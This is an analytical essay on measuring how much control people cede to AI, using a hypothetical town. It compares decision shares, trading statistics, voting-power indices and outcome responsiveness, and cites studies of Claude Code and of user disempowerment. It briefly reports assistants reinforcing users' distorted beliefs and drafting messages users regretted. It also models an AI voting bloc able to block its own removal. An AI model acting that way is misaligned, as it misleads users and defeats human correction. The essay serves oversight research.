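An average across sessions also gives a short session as much weight as a long one. Suppose a user makes 9 of the 10 decisions in one session and 9 of the 90 in another. Her average share is 50 percent, but she made only 18 of the 100 decisions. The town's figure also depends on whether we average the shares or pool the decisions. AI's share is 95 percent for permits, 50 percent for benefit claims, 25 percent for contracts and 0 percent for council votes, which average 42.5 percent. Pooling all the decisions gives 94.1 percent because nearly all of them are permits.

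The model's judgments are hard to check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions, which is not a demanding standard, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish which model was right. The number of actions Claude took after each prompt gives some support, because it varied roughly as we would expect if the model attributed decisions sensibly. Claude took around ten actions on average, about eight when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

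The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present to steer them, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so their share of decisions across all Claude Code activity is probably lower than these averages.

### One market, several shares

Researchers have a longer history of measuring what machines do in financial markets. High-frequency traders use programs that place, change and cancel orders in fractions of a second. Many of these programs are much simpler than current AI systems, but the statistics show how much a share can depend on the denominator.

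*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) covers 100 stocks in nine EU countries during May 2013. The study, done for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, defines a high-frequency trader in two ways, either as a firm whose main business is high-frequency trading or as any firm that changes or cancels its orders in a stock quickly enough. The Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) gives more recent figures for Japan. The table shows high-speed traders' percentage share of each market.

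| Market | Share of money traded | Share of completed trades | Share of orders placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU shares, May 2013, by main business | 24 | 30 | 58 |
| EU shares, May 2013, by speed of orders | 43 | 49 | 76 |
| Tokyo shares, January 2024 to June 2025 | 32 to 37 | 30 to 40 | about 75 |
| Osaka futures and options, January 2024 to June 2025 | 33 to 52 | about 65 | about 99 |

In the EU sample, machines' share of a single month's trading could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. Much of the difference between columns arises because high-frequency traders place many orders and cancel most of them before anyone accepts, so their share is largest when researchers count orders. The difference between the two EU rows comes mainly from investment banks. The first definition leaves out banks that also trade at high speed, while the second can also include those banks' slower orders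 for clients. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound.

The choice of total sometimes matters less. In figures ESMA collected from 52 trading venues for 2018 and 2019, high-frequency trading made up around 60 percent of share trading and 50 to 70 percent of share orders. In derivatives, people still made around 70 percent of trades without algorithms at the end of 2019, but firms that use algorithms placed most of the orders. ESMA suggests that these firms constantly quoted prices at which they would buy or sell, and that most quotes led to no trade. ESMA's figures use the definition in EU law, while those for 2013 use the researchers' own two definitions, so the 60 percent doesn't by itself show that high-frequency trading had grown.

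Which of the three columns to use depends on the purpose. A regulator worried that too many messages will overload an exchange's computers should count orders, while one worried about whose money moves prices might prefer value. Someone worried about human control would have to justify choosing one of them, and it isn't clear how. A program that cancels an order after a fifth of a second may have changed nothing, or it may have changed the price a pension fund paid.

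The share can also move for reasons that have little to do with machines. In Osaka, high-speed traders' share of the money traded was 45 percent in February 2025, 36 percent in March and 51 percent in April. It fell every March, June, September and December of the period and recovered a month later. Many futures contracts expire in those months, so the share probably fell because other investors were moving large holdings into new contracts, which increased the total traded.

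### What would a percentage point cost?

If A is the number of decisions AI makes and H the number people make, AI's share is

S = A/(A + H)

N is the total number of decisions, A + H. Delegating one human decision to AI leaves N unchanged and raises S by 1/N. In the town, N is 102,021, so delegating one more benefit claim raises S by about a thousandth of a percentage point. In a village office that makes 100 decisions a year, it raises S by one percentage point. A charge per percentage point would therefore cost the village about 1,000 times as much as the town for delegating the same decision.

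We could fix this by using the same N for everybody, such as the number of decisions in the whole country, but then the share is only the count divided by a constant. For the town, a charge of 3,061 euros per percentage point is the same as a charge of 3 euros per decision, and it has all the difficulties of counting decisions. The share differs from the count only when N changes, and then it can change in very odd ways.

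If the town asked its clerks to choose a color for each of 100,000 permit stickers, AI's share would fall from 94.1 to 47.5 percent (96,005 of 202,021 decisions), even though AI would make exactly the same decisions as before. If the town instead handed AI the council vote and had a clerk choose the colors of only two stickers, AI's share would still fall very slightly, hiding an important loss of control.

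The share can also rise without people losing anything. Suppose the town has 10,000 street lamps that have always burned at the same brightness, and it installs software that adjusts each one every night. That adds 3.65 million AI decisions a year, and AI's share of all decisions rises to 99.8 percent. Nobody used to make these decisions, so the software hasn't taken them from anyone. The 99 percent of orders in Osaka is probably a similar case, at least in part, since no human trader could have placed and withdrawn orders at that rate.

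Shares also can't be added or averaged across towns. If AI makes half of the 1,000 decisions in a neighboring town, its share across both towns is 93.7 percent, not the sum of 144.1 percent or the average of 72 percent. Calculating the joint share requires the total number of decisions in each town. Tons of carbon dioxide from different countries can be added directly because a ton is a fixed amount, but the number of decisions in a percentage point depends on the total.

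### The official who signs

These calculations assume that each decision belongs either to AI or to a person. In many offices an AI system recommends and a person signs, and statistics usually class the decision as the person's. For example, ESMA has clarified that under EU rules, an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade. If a trader accepted every alert for ten years, all of those trades would still be counted as human decisions.

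The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) drew the relevant distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss has to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous, so she won't pick one blindly. She finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. If she knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, as long as their interests overlap enough for this to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

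(1 − E)e

although the boss has the final say in every case.

In the town, officials award 15 of the 20 contracts. Suppose an AI system now recommends a winner for each of the 15, so e is 1. The officials study the bids closely enough to judge for themselves in one case out of five, so E is 0.2. On average, AI then has real authority over 12 of the 15 contracts. It also awards the other five outright, which brings its total to 17 out of 20. AI's share of contracts is 25 percent by formal authority and 85 percent by real authority.

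Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss with many subordinates has less time to look into each one's proposals, so her subordinates gain real authority. AI can have this effect without any change in the rules. If software lets an office process three times as many claims and the same officials sign them, each official has a third as much time for each claim, and E will probably fall.

Losing real authority isn't always bad for the boss. A subordinate who expects her to accept his proposals has more reason to work on good ones, and if the two want the same things, she loses little by accepting them. The same argument supports trusting a good adviser or a good AI system. But it holds only while their interests coincide, and a boss who rarely checks will have trouble noticing when they no longer do.

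### What an override rate can tell us

Boudreaux suggests recording how often people reject an AI system's proposals, which is the obvious way to find out who has real authority. Bloom and colleagues did something similar by scoring plant managers' authority over hiring. The rate at which Claude Code users interrupt Claude is a rough equivalent for AI.

Override rates are difficult to interpret without knowing how often the AI system was wrong. Suppose an official reviews 100 benefit claims that AI proposes to refuse, and overturns two of the refusals, an override rate of 2 percent. If those were the only two mistakes, she caught them all and is fully in charge. If there were 20 mistakes, she missed 18, and 18 families lost money because she approved the refusals.

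A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the record alone doesn't show why officials overturn fewer recommendations each year. The software may be improving, officials may have grown used to agreeing with it, or it may have learned to predict what they would have decided. In the last case, AI resembles Dahl's chameleon senator, who guesses how the majority will vote.

### Choices that are human in name

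People can keep formal authority over every decision and still let an AI system decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript usually doesn't show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential to distort her view of reality.

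Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret, and found distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

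AI's share of decisions would not reflect any of this. The user chose what to send and sent it herself, so every decision would count as hers.

The study's breakdown by subject is even stronger evidence against using AI's share of decisions to measure lost control. In these data, people seem to be most at risk in the areas where AI formally makes the smallest share of decisions. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and fewer than 1 percent of those about software development. Yet Anthropic found AI making about 80 percent of the execution decisions in software.

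That contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers were looking for distorted beliefs and values, and they first filtered out conversations with little relevance to these, such as purely technical work. Under their definition, a company that could no longer maintain its own software would not count as disempowered unless the loss also affected someone's beliefs, values or ability to act on them. They distinguish disempowerment from deskilling, using the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. This is reasonable for one driver, but a society that wants to be able to take decisions back also needs to know who runs the satellites and whether anyone could manage without them.

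Asking people whether they feel in charge may not solve the problem. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. Perhaps people enjoy having an assistant agree with them, or perhaps many of them want to defer. *Who's in Charge?* notes that deferring isn't harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors, and argues that what matters is where the deference leads.

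### Can people delegate more and control more?

Using AI's share of decisions to measure lost control assumes that people lose whatever control AI gains. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. If everybody used AI to write all their code, AI's share of coding decisions would be close to 100 percent, but programmers might get more of what they want than ever.

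Anthropic's coding study gives this objection some support. It rated each user's expertise in the task rather than their programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a program must enforce. Experts handed over more work with each prompt. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

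Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if the session appeared to achieve what the user wanted and there was hard evidence, such as a program passing its tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, and users with intermediate or greater expertise in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of cases, and everyone else in 5 to 7 percent. The gaps remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users from the same broad group of occupations, which suggests that experts didn't do better just because they chose easier tasks.

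If control includes being able to direct one's influence toward a desired outcome, these experts had more control than the novices even though they delegated more. But the study can't show whether they could take back the work they delegated. A lawyer who has Claude build a tool that finds missing clauses in contracts can do something she couldn't do before, but if the tool breaks and she can't read its code, she depends on Claude or a programmer to repair it. Anthropic also didn't observe whether people later used what they had made.

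The post suggests looking at how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the particular picture she has in mind has more control than another who keeps generating images until she likes one, which the post compares to curating. Both may leave every brushstroke to AI, so AI's share of the decisions could be the same. The post therefore recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with users, to figures on AI adoption.

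### Testing the people who approve

The post also proposes testing whether human approval is real by sending reviewers cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. This removes the main ambiguity in an override rate, because the testers know which recommendations are wrong.

The town could try this with the 1,000 benefit claims that its officials still decide. Suppose an AI system now makes a recommendation on each, and the town mixes in 50 invented claims with recommendations that are clearly wrong. If the officials reject 45 of those 50 recommendations, we might put their chance of judging a case for themselves, the E in Aghion and Tirole's model, at 0.9. AI would then have real authority over about 100 of the 1,000 claims. Together with the 1,000 it already decides alone, this makes 55 percent of all benefit claims. If the officials reject only five, E is 0.1 and AI's share is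 95 percent, although the town's records would show 50 percent in both cases.

This is a much better basis for a share than the name on the form, but it is still an estimate. Officials may catch an obvious error in an invented claim and miss the subtler errors that the software makes. One reader of the post raised this objection and added that an institution's incentives can make oversight fail even when reviewers can catch the problem. For example, an official may sign a refusal she can see is wrong because she would be blamed for making a payment against the software's advice. If the town asked her only to mark suspicious claims, she would pass the test, but the family would still not get the money.

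## Do voting-power indices measure lost control?

Measuring AI's share of decisions means assigning each decision either to AI or to a person. But councils, courts and shareholders' meetings decide by voting. If AI systems held some of the votes, their share of the votes could be very different from their share of the power. Voting-power indices account for this by measuring how often a voter is pivotal. Of the four candidate units, they come closest to Dahl's idea of power, because they depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

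### A vote that never mattered

From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of what later became the EU had six members. Under its main voting rule, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could therefore change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

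As Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain, Luxembourg would still have got its way half the time if every member had voted by flipping a coin. The six members can vote in 64 different ways, and Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 of them, by luck alone. France is on the winning side in 42. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who first studied voting power systematically, removed the luck with the formula

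ψ = 2r − 1

where r is the probability of being on the winning side. This gives 0 for Luxembourg and 31.25 percent for France.

Penrose noticed that ψ is also the probability that a voter is pivotal. The American jurist John Banzhaf arrived at much the same measure in 1965, so it is often called the Penrose-Banzhaf index. If there are n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If voter i is pivotal in ηᵢ of them, her absolute index is

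ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

For France, this is 10/32. The normalised index divides ηᵢ by the sum of η over all voters, so the shares add up to 100 percent. France's share is 10/42, or 23.8 percent.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. Imagine that the voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and that every order is equally likely. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival gives the proposal enough votes. Voter i's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that she is this voter:

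φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum is over every group of other voters that loses without her and wins with her, where s is the number of voters in the group. The factor s! is the number of orders in which that group could arrive before her, and (n − s − 1)! is the number of orders in which everyone else could arrive after her.

Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, argues that two ideas of power lie behind these indices. The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures influence over the outcome, while the Shapley-Shubik index is based on the share of a prize that a voter can expect, as when parties divide up the ministries in a new government. Influence seems closer to what people lose when they delegate, since a council setting the rules for benefits usually has no prize to divide.

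### An 11-seat council

Suppose the town's council has 11 members and needs six votes to pass a proposal. Some members start voting exactly as one AI system recommends, so they form a bloc, a group that always votes the same way. The other members vote independently, each equally likely to vote for or against. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of seats.

| Seats in the AI bloc | Share of seats | How often the bloc is pivotal | Bloc's normalised Banzhaf power | Bloc's Shapley-Shubik power | How often each other member is pivotal |
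|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 49.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 71.1 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 87.5 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 96.9 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With five seats, AI is one vote short of a majority, and the other six members can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A proposal fails if all six oppose it and passes if all six support it, however the AI bloc votes. In the other 62 cases the bloc decides the outcome, so it is pivotal 62/64 or 96.9 percent of the time.

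Each of the six other members faces five colleagues and the bloc, which together can also vote in 64 ways. Her vote decides the outcome only in the two where the bloc votes one way and all five colleagues vote the other, so she is pivotal 2/64, or 3.1 percent, of the time. The bloc's normalised power is 62/(62 + 6 × 2) = 62/74, or 83.8 percent.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives equal weight to every order in which the bloc and the six members can join. If the bloc comes first, it brings only five votes, so the next member is pivotal. If it comes last, the other six have already passed the proposal. The bloc is pivotal in the other five of its seven possible positions, so its index is 5/7, or 71.4 percent. *Voting power and voting blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2006) applied the absolute index to blocs in the same way for an imaginary body of 100 members.

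The normalised index would be the most convenient for comparing AI with people, but it can hide a loss of power that everybody shares. If the council began to require unanimity, each of 11 independent members would be pivotal once in 1,024 votes instead of about once in four, yet everyone's normalised power would still be 9.1 percent. Felsenthal and Machover warn that only the absolute index can be used to compare power under different rules. For example, when Spain and Portugal joined the Council of Ministers in 1986, Ireland's absolute power fell, but its normalised power rose because most of the other existing members lost much more.

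### What would a seat cost?

When a councillor lets the AI system choose her vote, the effect depends on how many colleagues have already done the same. The next table gives the percentage points that each seat adds to the bloc's power.

| Seat that AI gains | How often the bloc is pivotal | Normalised Banzhaf power | Shapley-Shubik power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Second | 24.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
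| Third | 21.9 | 15.1 | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 16.4 | 22.0 | 16.7 |
| Fifth | 9.4 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Sixth | 3.1 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Which seat matters most depends on the index: the first or second by the absolute index, the fifth by the normalised Banzhaf index and the sixth by the Shapley-Shubik index. At 1,000 euros per percentage point, the sixth councillor to delegate her vote would owe about 3,100, 16,200 or 28,600 euros respectively. If six councillors delegated their votes on the same day, nobody could tell which of them should be charged as the sixth.

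Unlike tons of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage whoever emits them, seats on this council are not interchangeable. A bloc's voting power also need not equal the sum of its members' voting power. In the early Council of Ministers, the absolute indices of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 81.25 percent, but Felsenthal and Machover show that if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have been pivotal only 75 percent of the time.

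They also describe a case where voting power does have a price. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about how the members will vote. If a member offers to sell you her vote, the most you should pay is £1 million multiplied by her absolute index. On a council with no bloc, her vote is worth about £246,000. If AI already has five seats, a remaining member's vote is worth only £31,250.

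This calculation combines the probability of changing the result with the stake, which is better than using either unit alone. But it measures what a vote is worth to the buyer, which can be very different from what everyone else loses. The last independent members' votes are cheap because the bloc has already taken most of their power, yet buying one more would give AI a majority.

### One bloc and many small voters

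A bloc can become powerful with a much smaller share of the votes if the other voters are numerous and disorganized. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calculates the power of a voter with 20 percent of the votes when many small voters share the other 80 percent equally and a proposal needs half the votes.

| Number of small voters | Large voter's normalised Banzhaf power | Large voter's Shapley-Shubik power |
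|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 150 | 91.11% | 24.50% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 250 | 99.59% | 25.10% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

If 20 percent of a company's shareholders let the same AI system vote for them, one index would give that system about a quarter of the power and the other nearly all of it. The difference comes from what each index assumes about the small voters.

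The Banzhaf index assumes that each voter flips a separate coin. With 300 small voters, the number in favor will usually be within about 9 of 150. The large voter has as many votes as 75 of them, so it decides the result whenever between 113 and 187 are in favor, which is almost always. With 50 small voters it is already pivotal about 94 percent of the time, so its chance of being pivotal rises only a little as their number grows. Its normalised power rises mainly because each small voter's chance of being pivotal falls, from about 2 percent when there are 50 of them to less than 1 in 250,000 when there are 300.

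The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same result as assuming that the small voters' votes are correlated, with every level of support among them from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The large voter decides the result only if between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of them are in favor. That range covers a quarter of the possibilities, so the large voter's power is close to 25 percent however many small voters there are. For a large voter with a share w of the votes, Shapley-Shubik power approaches w/(1 − w) as the number of small voters grows, while normalised Banzhaf power approaches 100 percent.

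Petróczy uses only the Banzhaf index to study the International Monetary Fund, citing the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's actual influence in such bodies. But the near-total power in the last row depends on 300 people voting independently. If they read the same newspapers, or have the same reason to dislike a proposal, they will often outvote the large voter.

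AI systems may already vote in some organizations that govern themselves through blockchain software, where people usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes keeping AI agents' voting power below a fixed fraction of the total, and notes that no such organization enforces a limit. It also cites research that found average participation of 6.3 percent. If AI agents held 5 percent of the votes and always used them, and only 6.3 percent of the remaining votes were used, the agents would cast about 46 percent of the votes.

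The right limit would depend on the organization. On the 11-seat council, a limit of 46 percent of the votes would still let an AI bloc be pivotal 96.9 percent of the time.

### Would different models vote alike?

The council's AI seats form a perfect bloc because they all follow one system. Research on AI models' mistakes suggests that if five councillors chose assistants from five companies, their votes would be only partly independent.

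Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

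They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some agreement among the models is desirable, since some applicants are better qualified, but it still leaves a rejected applicant with fewer independent chances than the number of firms suggests.

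Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent voters a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With k models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

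k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, so people also share mistakes, but less often.

Other recent results are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops and estimated that they were worth 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

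The evidence is weaker for questions without a right answer. Earlier research had described an "artificial hivemind", in which different models give nearly the same response even to creative prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that the test used in that research was too easy to pass. Of the pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still counted as converging, partly because any two answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Changing the prompt also made the responses more varied. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind exists.

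None of these studies asked models to vote on a town's priorities, but we can work out what Kohli's correlation would mean for the council if it applied there. Suppose that five AI systems, each from a different company, hold one seat each. Each system follows a common inclination five times out of eight and otherwise votes at random, which gives a correlation of 0.39 between any two of them. A proposal then passes 85 percent of the time if the common inclination favors it and 15 percent if not, a difference of 70 percentage points. The difference would be 97 points if one system held all five seats, and 71 points if one system held three. By this measure, five systems with one seat each have about as much combined influence as one system with three seats.

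*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) likewise applies what amounts to Dahl's formula to a single voter. The result equals the Penrose-Banzhaf index if every other voter decides by coin flip.

### Which groups can decide?

Moon and Boudreaux's formal model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, and it doesn't require anyone to guess how often people agree. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group able to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the matter.

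Without AI, the 11-seat council has 462 minimal coalitions, each with six people. If AI takes five seats and we count the bloc as one participant, there are only seven. Six of these pair the bloc with one person, and the seventh is all six people. This changes all three metrics that Moon and Boudreaux propose. Decisive coalitions are distributed very differently, the smallest has two participants instead of six, and AI belongs to six of the seven.

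When AI takes a sixth seat, the model reaches its end state, in which the AI bloc is the only minimal coalition and is decisive for all choices. A mayor who decided everything would also be the only minimal coalition, as would 11 people who had to agree unanimously, so whether this end state means a loss of human control depends on who belongs to the coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for AI to reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in deciding. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the decisive groups, as they do on the council. In AI agenda control, they shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

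Voting-power indices can mislead when fewer people make decisions. If a town cut its council from 11 people to three because software now did most of the work, each remaining member would be pivotal 50 percent of the time, up from 24.6 percent. Anyone who looked only at the remaining members would conclude that people had gained power. The indices also don't measure agenda control, because they are the same for 11 people who vote on proposals chosen by AI as for 11 who write their own.

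For areas such as democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. That minimum would need careful thought, as the council example shows. A rule requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would be met even if an AI bloc held five seats. The bloc would need only one of the six people to agree with it, and it could usually find one.

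They also recommend that organizations track how these coalitions change and test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model affects human decisions.

### Do the indices describe real votes?

Political scientists disagree about whether voting-power indices are useful for studying politics. In 1999 Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that the indices leave out voters' preferences. Suppose five members of the council always side with residents over parking, five always side with commuters, and the eleventh has no fixed view. The eleventh member decides every vote on parking, but the index gives all 11 the same 24.6 percent.

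Max Albert went further in 2003, arguing that the theory of power indices has no testable implications and is, as a scientific theory, a branch of probability which "can safely be ignored by political scientists". *The voting power approach*, a reply to Albert, accepts that the theory makes no testable predictions but defends it as a theory of measurement.

The assumption that people vote at random fits real elections badly. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared it with results from American and European elections. If people voted at random, the chance that one vote decides an election would fall with the square root of the number of voters, but in the data it falls roughly in proportion to the number itself. With 100 times as many voters, a single vote would be a tenth as likely to be decisive by the standard index, but about a hundredth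 as likely in practice.

The reason is that large electorates are rarely as evenly divided as the coin flips imply. If a million voters each flipped a coin, the result would almost always be within a tenth of a percentage point of a tie, and each voter would be decisive about once in 1,250 elections. If the result instead varied by about five percentage points around a tie, which is more realistic, each voter would be decisive about once in 125,000 elections.

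*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes when people bargained in online chat rooms. But the experimenters removed or reduced most political forces other than vote trading, so the result doesn't show that the indices reflect power in ordinary elections.

AI panels don't vote like independent coin flips either. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports a test in which seven models judged whether 3,241 pieces of computer code were correct. They split four to three in 16.2 percent of cases. Only the four judges in the majority are pivotal in such a split, so the average judge was pivotal about 9 percent of the time, while the index would predict 31 percent. The low rate partly reflects well on the models, since good judges of the same code should usually agree.

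Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running part of a test suite on the code. On the four-to-three votes, this raised the panel's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on average. It changed nothing in the other cases, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. For the same reason, if the town replaced one of seven such AI judges with an official, she would be unable to affect the result in about 84 percent of cases.

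Members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to one another on an online platform called LiquidFeedback, and some collected many votes. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) found that these super-voters used less power than they had, because they tended to vote with the majority. Standard indices underestimated their potential power, while an index that allowed for actual voting patterns predicted it closely. Similarly, an AI bloc with five council seats might rarely change a result if it usually agreed with the other members, and the town could get used to the bloc without noticing how much power it had.

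In reply to such criticisms, Felsenthal and Machover say that the indices measure what a voter has "by virtue of the rule", as distinct from actual voting power, which also depends on preferences, alliances and persuasion. Leech (2003) likewise says in *The utility of the voting power approach* that Albert overlooked the difference between indices based only on the rules and measures based on how people vote.

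This is a good defence for some purposes. A town deciding whether to give AI four seats or five doesn't know what issues will come up in the next twenty years, or how the system will vote after its maker has updated it several times. It would be unwise to rely on the system's record of agreeing with everyone else. An index based on the voting rules shows how much power the town would be handing over if the system stopped agreeing. But to find out how much control people have already lost, the town would need to look at actual votes, and at whether the same few people or companies influence many of them.

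### AI scores zero in the town

The town's AI systems have no seats on the council, so their voting power is zero by every index. They still decide permits, benefit claims and contracts without voting. We could treat each of these decisions as a vote by a one-member committee, in which the AI is always pivotal. AI would then score 100 percent on each decision, and the scores would add up to 96,005, the same as the count of delegated decisions.

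If the council gave AI its vote on the rules, the count would barely change, but AI's power over the rules, as measured by the indices, would rise from zero to 100 percent.

Voting-power indices also come closer than the other three units to measuring whether the outcome would differ if people wanted something else. But they measure this for the voter, who may not be the person whose wishes matter. Suppose an AI system holds a seat and always votes as a majority of its district's residents instructs, while a human councillor ignores her own residents. The index counts the AI system's seat as a loss of human power and the councillor's as none, although residents have more control over the AI system's vote.

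An index doesn't show who set the options or how much depends on the choice. The five-seat bloc is pivotal 96.9 percent of the time whether the council is naming a sports centre or deciding who qualifies for benefits. Multiplying the index by the stake in each decision would help, if the town could estimate that stake. The index also treats each vote separately, so a vote that changes the voting rules counts the same as any other.

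The indices are more informative about whether people can take a decision back, at least if AI seats can vote on their own removal. When AI has four seats and opposes removal, six of the seven other members have to support it. When AI has five seats, all six other members have to agree, so any one of them can keep the system in place. When AI has six seats, the other five members can no longer remove it by voting.

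## Can control be measured by how outcomes respond to what people want?

Voting-power indices depend on what would happen if a voter changed her vote. The rival approach measures how far an outcome would change if people wanted something else, whether or not they have a vote, so it can compare a council with a piece of software. For example, the fixed system that would keep residents first whatever the town wanted has a responsiveness of zero.

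### From votes to wishes

In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) define a person's power over a decision as how sensitive the outcome is to her actions or preferences. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if her actions or preferences had been different.

Suppose three councillors decide by majority what percentage of the town's parking spaces to open to commuters. They want 20, 50 and 60 percent, and they can keep making proposals, so they settle on the middle position, 50. If the middle councillor comes to want 55, the outcome becomes 55. The outcome changes by as much as her preference did, so her power is 1. If the first councillor comes to want 25 instead of 20, the outcome stays at 50, so her power is 0.

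All three have the same voting power by any standard index, so this measure includes the preferences that critics said the indices left out. But if the middle councillor came to want 70, she would no longer be in the middle and, oddly, would lose all her power even though nobody had changed the rules. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* answers a related objection from Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler, who argued in 2005 that power is a "generic ability" and that indices based on people's preferences and strategies are conceptually meaningless. One response is to average her power over all the preferences that she and her colleagues might have, as Napel and Widgrén do when judging the rules rather than a particular decision. For a yes-or-no vote in which everyone is equally likely to want either result, this average is the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

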